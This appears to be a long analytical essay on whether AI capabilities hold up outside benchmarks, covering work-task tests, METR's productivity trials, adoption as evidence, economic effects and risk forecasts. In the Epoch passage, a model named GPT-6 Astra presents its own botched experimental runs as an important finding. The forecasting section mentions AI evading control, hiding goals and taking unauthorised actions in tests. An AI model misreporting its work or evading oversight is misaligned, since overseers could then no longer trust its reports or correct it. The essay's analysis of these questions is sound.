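OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, other experts carried them out, and a third group compared the results without knowing which came from AI. GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied in 74% of comparisons and won outright in 60%.

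Mercor, a company that hires experts to help develop AI, deliberately made APEX-Agents messier. In one task, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal information as European law defines it. The files it can search include material about an unrelated client and about privacy laws outside Europe. This makes the test more like office work. But Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the 30% may be lower than a model would score on typical work of this kind.

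The RLI and GDPval both ask human experts to compare AI work with a professional's, but GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, though at a lower reasoning setting. The RLI's projects take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer projects within the index. A model may take minutes to make a graphic that takes a person hours, yet models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person. The kind of work therefore probably matters more than its length, and no single score can represent "real work" in general.

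Brand and Burnham also found faults in the tests. About 5% of GDPval's tasks involve something like forecasting a period that is now over, so a model with internet access can look up what happened. APEX-Agents gave models 79 tools to manage, many of them unnecessary, which may have lowered the scores. Epoch AI labels the RLI "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page, meaning that it can't assess the benchmark properly from what its makers have published.

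In October 2026, Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades code on whether a project's maintainer would merge it, the same question METR had asked. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 leads with 49.1%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%. We can't compare these scores with METR's adjusted average of 33% because the tasks are different. But all four scores are far below the 97% that Claude Opus 5 reached on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that writing code a maintainer would accept is still much harder for AI than writing code that passes a familiar set of tests.

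### A test inside one company

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, which added some of the missing company context. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results as they would an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

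Hong and colleagues still count every task as a failure, because a manager would have sent all the work back. In one case Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who made this mistake would need close supervision, however good the rest of the report was.

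Hong (2026) reports in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of the six models tested, including the newest, met the standard for an employee.

Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now uses AI for part of that work. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, their tests will always show AI failing, even as AI takes over more of the job.

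How well AI appears to do also depends heavily on the standard that testers choose. Researchers at MIT scored AI work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits and 9 meant superior. According to Fortune (2026), models from late 2025 reached 7 on about 65% of tasks but never had more than a 50% chance of reaching 9. A company that needs routine summaries and one that sells expert advice could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from these results.

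### Do the results favour the sceptic?

These results support the sceptic's doubts about what benchmark scores mean. METR's maintainers and the RLI's human judges both found AI work less useful than automatic scoring had suggested, and Epoch's staff would have sent back work that met 65% of their requirements. A 90% score on a benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 90% of someone's job.

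AI scores have also risen quickly on a test of real work. Mazeika and colleagues designed the RLI to measure how much remote work AI could automate, and in 2025 they concluded that it was far from capable of doing so. The best score then was 2.5%. About a year later, it was more than 16 times as high. Several other models had also scored about 20% by then, so the rise doesn't depend on Anthropic's best result alone.

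Simple arithmetic shows why scores on whole projects can stay low for a long time and then climb steeply. Suppose a client rejects any work that misses even one of ten requirements, and that the agent's chances of meeting each one are independent.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the client accepts the work |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

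On these assumptions, the automation rate rises from 2.5% to 41.3% if the success rate on each requirement rises from about 69% to 92%. That improvement is large, but much smaller than the sixteenfold rise in the automation rate. A low automation rate is also a poor reason to be confident that AI will remain unable to do the work, because an agent that meets most of the requirements may still fail nearly every project.

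Future scores on the RLI may be less informative. Most of its projects are private, which limits direct leaks, but developers now quote the index when they launch models, so they have a reason to train on similar commissions. A model trained on thousands of 3D design jobs would get better at 3D design, but its score could exaggerate how well it would do at other remote work.

Even a score of 41.3% may be less useful to a client than it sounds. An agent with that score would do about four projects in ten well, and the client would have to work out which ones. The RLI's judges took only 11 minutes on average to check a project, so using the agent could still be worthwhile for work that takes a person 11 hours. But the judges had a professional's version to compare with, which a client wouldn't have.

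### What the tests leave out

The RLI excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as managing a project. It also excludes physical work and work whose effects take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system could therefore score 100% and still do worse than people at other kinds of remote work.

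Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, and that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. The excluded work makes up a large part of most jobs. A lawyer, for example, may spend the morning drafting a contract, which a test can imitate, and the afternoon persuading a nervous client to sign it.

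Ordinary benchmarks and tests of paid work also share some gaps. Both usually give the system a task that someone has already defined, although deciding what needs doing is often the hardest part of a job. Both normally score the result once, soon after the system submits it. A maintainer who approves a change today may discover in six months that it makes the program hard to extend, and neither kind of score would reflect that.

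Finally, these tests mostly measure what an AI system can do alone. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI systems scored very high, workers would delegate tasks to them and check the results more often than companies would use them to replace whole jobs. Researchers have to study people who use AI to find out how much more they get done with its help.

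## Does wide use show that AI systems work?

Wide use is good evidence that an AI system works when its users can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. It is much weaker evidence of how much time or money the system saves, because even experienced users misjudge the savings. In a randomized trial in 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

### How many people use AI?

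In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. A month later, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google's parent company Alphabet announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. We can't add these figures because many people use both products. A monthly count also includes people who opened the app only once that month.

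Far fewer people use AI for long or technical jobs. ChatGPT Work and the programming agent Codex have more than 35 million weekly users, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese technology report. That is about 3% of OpenAI's total.

Surveys of employees show a similar drop from occasional to regular use. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, based on results from the polling company Gallup for the third quarter of 2026. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a separate study by Gallup and two partners, which found that 28% used it at least weekly.

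A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% for computing and publishing firms. The figure for all businesses is lower than Gallup's 53% partly because most businesses are small and because employees can ask a chatbot for help even if their employer hasn't adopted AI.

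Most of these people presumably think AI helps them. Frequent users told Gallup that they spend less time searching for information and writing, though most reported no change in mental effort. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that people who use AI at work were more likely to have good jobs already. So if AI users are more productive than their colleagues, AI may not be the reason.

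### Two widely used products that performed badly

The British businessman James McCormick sold the ADE 651 as a long-range bomb detector. It was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna, and it had no power source or working parts. He had developed it from a novelty golf-ball finder that cost less than $20. The New York Times reported in November 2009 that Iraq had bought about 1,500 of the devices for $85 million. Police used them at checkpoints across Baghdad in a year when car and truck bombs killed hundreds of people there.

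The police could easily believe in the device because bombs are rare. If one vehicle in 100,000 carries a bomb, a guard who waves every vehicle through will be right 99,999 times out of 100,000. The antenna also moved, because tiny, unintended hand movements could swing it. When it pointed at a harmless car, the guards searched it and lost a few minutes.

Two people working for the New York Times, both licensed to carry guns, drove two rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints that used the device, and nobody found them. The Iraqi general in charge of bomb disposal was not persuaded. He put a grenade and a pistol in plain view in his office and let a reporter try the device. It failed for the reporter but pointed to the weapons for a policeman, who could also see them. The general told the reporter, "You need more training." This is the experimenter's regress again, since he judged the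 operator's skill by whether the device pointed to the weapons.

A London court convicted McCormick of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to ten years in prison. Iraq's prime minister did not order the police to stop using the detectors until 2016, after another bombing in Baghdad killed more than 300 people.

The other case involves a genuine product that worked somewhat, but less well than its users thought. Epic Systems sells patient-record software to many American hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals used its built-in model to predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that is often fatal unless doctors treat it early. The model was a statistical formula, not a chatbot. It calculated a risk score from the patient's records every 15 minutes or so, and a high score could trigger an alert.

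Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model against 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Patient developed sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

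The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 (12%) had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis that doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

Wong and colleagues also calculated how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. It did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and the 76–83% that Epic had reported. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning the model needs before a hospital uses it. But changing the alert level only trades missed cases for false alarms and doesn't affect the 63%. Patrick Lyons and colleagues later found that the same measure ranged from 55% to 73% across nine other hospitals.

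In 2024, another Michigan group reported in NEJM AI why the model may have looked better to its users than it was. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A doctor who saw an alert for a patient already under treatment would think the model was right, even though the alert added no new information.

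### When is use good evidence?

In both cases, people would have kept using the product whether it worked or not. By Bayes' rule, continued use is evidence that a product works only to the extent that it is more likely when the product works. Suppose 90% of buyers keep using a product that works and 80% keep using one that doesn't. Continued use is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the product works (90 ÷ 80), so it gives an outsider almost no evidence. If only 10% would keep using a product that doesn't work, continued use is nine times as likely if the product works, which is considerable evidence.

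So the value of the evidence depends on what makes people give up a product that fails. Three conditions matter most:

- *Users soon see whether the result is right.* The guards in Baghdad almost never did, because nearly every vehicle was harmless. Doctors didn't see the sepsis cases that the model had missed until later, and had no particular reason to connect them with the model.
- *Users can compare alternatives.* A hospital got the sepsis model with its records system, and could not easily run a rival model on the same patients. Nobody at a checkpoint compared the ADE 651 with a sniffer dog.
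- *The people who choose the product bear the cost of its failures.* Officials in Iraq chose the detector, and people in markets and ministries died. Some officials were also taking bribes, which gave them a reason to go on buying it.

Having more users doesn't make up for a missing condition. If none of them can see the failures, they all make the same mistake, like the laboratories with the same faulty thermometer. Later buyers may also have chosen the product only because others had.

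### Coding, translation, medical advice and companionship

Programming meets the conditions best. Programmers can tell within seconds if a program doesn't run, they can switch to a rival model the same afternoon, and they or their employers suffer the consequences of mistakes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, notes that Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which its engineers then approve. It also reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week that contain no human-written code. Google sells AI, so it has a reason to boast, but neither company could run for long on code that didn't work. Use is weaker evidence of quality that shows only later, such as whether another programmer can maintain the code. METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the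 AI changes that had passed automatic tests.

How well wide use shows that AI translation works depends on whether users can detect its errors. Someone who knows both languages can spot an error at once, but most people use a translator because they don't know one of the languages. They can tell only whether the result reads well, and modern systems write fluently even when they get the meaning wrong. A tourist who uses a translator to order food finds out whether it worked when the dish arrives, so a great many successes of this kind are decent evidence that everyday translation works. They are weak evidence that it works for contracts, because a company that signs a mistranslated contract may not find out for years.

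Wide use is even weaker evidence for medical advice, because most minor illnesses get better by themselves. A patient who follows useless advice for a cold will recover in about a week and may credit the advice. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years on this kind of evidence. Patients suffer the consequences of bad advice, but they can't see what would have happened otherwise. Hundreds of millions of satisfied users would therefore not show that a chatbot gives good medical advice. It might, but the evidence has to come from trials or from comparing its answers with correct diagnoses.

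An AI companion is different because the user's own reaction is part of what the product is for. People's returning every evening to talk to one is good evidence that they enjoy it. It isn't evidence that the companion understands them, since people also became attached to ELIZA, which understood nothing they typed. It also doesn't show that they are less lonely after a year than they would have been without the companion, because they can't observe how that year would have gone. A company that sells subscriptions also earns more when people find it hard to stop.

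### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

A programmer can see that a piece of code works but can't see how long the same job would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference in time. The researchers, at METR, recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their public software projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

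The trial ran as follows:

1. Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. There were 246 in all, taking two hours on average.
2. The programmer predicted how long each job would take with and without AI.
3. The equivalent of a coin toss decided whether AI was allowed for that job. It was allowed for 136 jobs and forbidden for 110.
4. The programmer did the work, recorded the screen, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the time. METR paid $150 an hour.

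When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Those were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

The programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a saving, with an average of 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine learning experts.

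Random assignment makes this result convincing. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between programmers could not explain it. They also chose the jobs before knowing whether they could use AI. In many earlier experiments, researchers had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without anybody getting more done. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites the best known of these, three field experiments with 4,867 programmers in which access to AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. In another experiment, which found a speed-up of 56%, people wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data.

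Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done there. The AI was also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

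Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting and checking the results. That may be why they felt faster, since some said using AI took less effort. A large share also kept using Cursor, which fewer than half of them had tried before the trial.

The trial was small, and nearly everything about it favoured the human programmers. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could well speed up people who are starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to produce a speed-up even in this setting. The 19% is therefore not good evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened should remain relevant for longer, because better AI does not obviously make people better at guessing how long a job would have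 taken without it.

### Why it became hard to repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. The trial involved 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
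| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new ranges include zero, so by themselves they don't show that AI saved any time. METR (2026) still thinks it probably did, and by more than the table suggests, because many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because the coin toss might force them to do those tasks by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

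An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to 2 hours and makes no difference to the other five. If the programmer submits all ten, the tasks take 60 hours with AI and 100 without, a saving of 40%. If the programmer holds back four of the five that AI does well, the remaining six take 52 hours with AI and 60 without, and the measured saving falls to 13%.

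The problem continued after the coin toss. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, the average time without AI looks shorter than it should. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away people who would have worked without AI for more money. Programmers who did something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

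The programmers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them. They turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing so that they could keep using it, which is stronger evidence than a survey answer. But the programmers in the first trial also liked the tools that were slowing them down. People may refuse to give up AI because it makes the work more pleasant. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

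### Newer estimates

Few people will now work without AI, so METR has tried comparing one model with another. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to make a program that trains AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

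Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that AI does best. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the improvement from one model to another, not the total benefit of AI. The task also had a measurable running time, which suits AI better than research with no clear score.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but the chart might hardly matter to the project.

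Even the lower figures are probably too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed by at least two measures that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown.

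The largest claims come from the AI companies. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, worked out what this would mean for research. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and AI multiplies their code by M, a standard economic model implies that their output grows by:

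M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This assumes that writing code took half their time (β = 0.5), that AI didn't help with the rest, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. But in METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote, by a rough estimate, 1.83 times as many lines for the same job. If the same is true at Anthropic, its output of useful code grew by a factor of about 4.4, and Kwa puts the gain in research output at around twofold. Research also requires computing power, which AI coding tools don't increase. On one estimate that Kwa cites, the 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output from eight times as much code would speed up AI progress as a whole by a factor of only about 1.8.

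METR reached a similar figure using a different method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because of AI. The estimate has a wide range, roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR saw confidential evidence for the estimate, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so other outsiders can't check it.

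Some public evidence comes from OpenAI's Codex, whose code anyone can read. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced more work than a person could do unaided in 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. But on a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler.

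### From more code to more software

Customers use finished programs, so a surge in code matters only if it results in more or better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, using records from Microsoft, which owns the site, to see when each of them began using AI tools. They matched each one with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. By the time programmers had adopted the latest agents, their output had changed as follows:

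| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 times |

People may adopt a tool when they are about to do more work anyway, which would exaggerate all of these figures. Demirer and colleagues checked for this and found that the groups' trends did not differ before adoption. They also found that the number of new apps in four app stores had risen since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps had not. Either many of the extra apps weren't much good or customers hadn't found them yet.

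The gains were even smaller inside companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all, using a sample of 718 firms. After a firm adopted agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code. The number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no significant change in employment.

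Human review seems to limit output. In these firms, reviews took longer after programmers started using agents, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. *Vibe Coding* cites similar figures from the analytics company Faros AI, whose panel covers 22,000 programmers. Individuals kept their gains, but review times, bugs and failures in live software all grew several times faster than those gains.

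Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. If writing code and reviewing it are equally important, and each starts at 1, then:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

| Code | Review | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Unchanged | 1.21 |
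| Ten times as much | Unchanged | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 1.26 |
| Doubled | Doubled | 2.00 |

In this example, even unlimited free code raises output by only 26% if people review no more code than before. A perfect programming system and a good one would have almost the same effect on the company's output. The company could raise output further by moving programmers from writing code to reviewing it, or by letting AI do some of the reviewing, but both changes take time and the second requires trust in the AI.

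### Company profits and the economy

AI's effect on profits is even harder to find. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey the consultancy McKinsey published that August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. These are managers' estimates, which may be no more accurate than those of METR's programmers. The share could also have stayed flat while the effects grew among the 37%. Still, if AI were transforming most businesses, more of them should have reported an effect on profit.

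The economist Jason Furman was similarly cautious about AI's effect on the whole American economy in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money for data centres goes on imports, which don't count towards US output. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

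The 0.3% comes from construction and equipment, so it doesn't show that AI works, although it is sometimes cited as proof. It would be the same if the data centres did nothing useful once they were finished, just as building a railway that nobody uses raises GDP for a while. Only the productivity figures help show whether people get more done with AI, and so far they show little gain.

### How can the gains be small if the abilities are real?

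Part of the answer is that small shares multiply. We can take the 28% of US employees who use AI at least weekly and suppose, for illustration, that it helps with a quarter of their working hours and saves 30% of the time on those:

0.28 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 2%

That is 2% of all working time. If people turn half of it into extra work and spend the rest on longer breaks or less important tasks, output rises by about 1%. This gain would be hard to see if it were spread over three or four years, because US productivity growth can change by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons.

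The statistics also miss some benefits. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a tenancy agreement is better off, but GDP doesn't rise. It may fall slightly if they would otherwise have paid a lawyer.

Large gains from earlier technologies took a long time to show up. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. The economic historian Paul David found a longer delay with electricity. Factories began to install electric motors in the late 19th century, but at first many owners just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their factories around many small motors.

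These precedents show that a delay is possible, but they can't show that AI's gains will arrive. People remember electricity and computers because they succeeded, and a disappointing technology would also have small gains in its early years. The sceptic may be right that AI will be worth less than investors hope.

That would still be a different kind of failure from cold fusion's, which has produced no working product to measure. METR, by contrast, had to redesign its trial of an AI tool because programmers would not give the tool up.

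## Do confirmed capabilities make forecasts of dangerous AI more credible?

Confirmed capabilities make these forecasts more credible, because an AI system has to work before it can be dangerous. But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on how far the systems will improve, what people will do with them and whether anyone can stop the damage. Even when other laboratories confirm a discovery within months, people can be badly wrong about what will follow from it, as they were with high-temperature superconductors.

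### A confirmed discovery that people oversold

In April 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, physicists at IBM's Zurich laboratory, submitted a paper to a German journal. They had made a ceramic of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen that conducted electricity without resistance below about 30 kelvin, or −243 °C. The previous record temperature for superconductivity, set in 1973, was 23 kelvin. They claimed only "possible" superconductivity, because they had not yet measured whether the material expelled magnetic fields.

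Other laboratories soon confirmed the superconductivity that Bednorz and Müller had reported, which never happened with LK-99. Within a year, according to Physics World, researchers had reported another material that worked at 90 kelvin. It could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 kelvin, while earlier superconductors needed expensive liquid helium. Several thousand scientists took up the subject, according to Fossheim's *Johannes Georg Bednorz*. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize in October 1987, only 18 months after submitting their paper.

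The press expected a great deal from superconductivity. Invention & Technology's *Understanding Superconductivity* lists cheaper power transmission, magnetic levitation and ultrafast computers among the predicted breakthroughs. Bednorz was more careful, saying in 1988 that it was better to "keep the optimism on a low level" (Cartwright, *Temperatures rising*, 2018).

Bednorz was right. Power companies have installed a few superconducting cables, including one on Long Island and one in Chicago, but the grid still relies on copper and aluminium. Engineers designed Japan's levitating test train around an older superconductor that needs liquid helium. The new materials are used in powerful magnets for research and for experimental fusion reactors.

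The laboratories had confirmed the temperature, but a useful cable also depends on other properties of the material. The new materials are brittle, and current passes poorly between crystals that point in different directions. Manufacturers had to learn to grow thin, well-aligned layers on flexible metal tape, which is difficult and expensive. Repeating the original experiment could not have shown how long that would take.

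The temperature records for superconductors also show how badly a trend can mislead forecasters. Between 1911 and 1973 the record rose from 4 to 23 kelvin, about 0.3 kelvin a year. At that rate, it would have reached 90 kelvin in about 2190, two centuries later than it did. But someone who extrapolated the jump from 30 to 90 kelvin in a year would have expected room-temperature superconductors by about 1990. The record at normal pressure reached roughly 135 kelvin in the mid-1990s and then hardly changed for 25 years.

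### Self-driving cars arrived late

In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none got further than about 7 miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, so several independent teams had shown that a computer could drive a long way without help.

Company leaders then made confident forecasts about self-driving cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

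All three were wrong, but so was anyone who concluded from the missed dates that driverless cars would never work. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities.

Much of the delay came from rare events. Road accidents in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving *N* million miles without a death would be about:

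e^(−*N*/100)

If self-driving cars were as deadly as human drivers, the chance of their causing no deaths would fall to 5% at about 300 million miles. A company would therefore need roughly that many miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. A 132-mile race could show that the cars worked, but it would give almost no evidence of how often they would kill someone.

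The same arithmetic weakens a common argument against AI risk, that nothing catastrophic has happened yet. If the risk of a catastrophe were 5% a year, any given year would still have a 95% chance of passing without one.

### What else a forecast of catastrophe needs

Replication confirms an effect, but a forecast needs further premises. For AI, the argument usually runs:

1. AI systems can do the tasks that outsiders have measured.
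2. The systems will keep improving until they could cause a catastrophe, for example by disabling essential services in many countries or by evading human control.
3. People will use them for such harm, or the systems will pursue harmful goals of their own.
4. Safeguards will fail, both those in the systems and those in the world around them.

| Premise | What people have measured | What nobody has measured |
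|---|---|---|
| Present ability | Scores, proofs and finished work | Abilities that a system might hide |
| Continued progress | Past improvement, including a recent speed-up | Whether it will last |
| Misuse | More cyberattacks that use AI | Attacks on a catastrophic scale |
| Harmful goals | Unauthorised actions in some tests | Whether a system has lasting goals that it conceals |
| Failure of safeguards | Particular failures in tests and at poorly defended organisations | Whether every layer would fail together |

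We can calculate how much a confirmed ability should change a forecast that depends on it. If the catastrophe can't happen without the ability, then:

new probability of catastrophe = old probability ÷ probability previously given to the ability

Suppose two people both put the risk at 2%, but one thought AI had a 20% chance of ever having the necessary ability and the other thought it had an 80% chance. If they learn that AI has it, the first should raise the estimate to 10% and the second to 2.5%. So among people who started with the same estimate of the risk, those who most doubted that AI would have the ability should raise their estimates the most.

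The confirmed ability also has to be relevant to the forecast. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that AI can reason through long problems, which would help with many dangerous projects, but it doesn't show that AI can carry one out.

People who agree about the test results can still disagree widely about the risk. Someone who gives each of the other three premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a risk of 0.9³, or 73%, while someone who gives each 10% gets 0.1%. Each estimate has to assume the earlier premises because the premises are connected. For example, safeguards that contain today's systems may not contain much more capable ones.

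### Cyberattacks that use AI

The best recent evidence of misuse comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend against hackers. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software designed to help organisations test their own defences. The software let them search for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly.

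The agency had partly predicted the "marked rise" three weeks before reporting it. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. According to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), software companies were already finding and fixing far more weaknesses than before, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them.

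That is a modest success for a forecast based on capabilities, but the same agency made the prediction and judged the result, and Martin reports no count of the attacks. The NCSC also said that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so some of the rise could come from attacks being easier to notice.

The attacks so far are far from catastrophic. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities, and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but doesn't predict a fundamental change in their goals.

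Both sides can use this evidence. Sceptics can point out that ordinary defences still work. But many organisations have neglected those defences for years, and got away with it because searching for their mistakes took attackers too much time. A forgotten password that nobody would have found by hand can be worth finding once the search takes almost no effort. The agency's assessment may also soon be out of date. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it warns that progress in the leading models changes the risk for all organisations.

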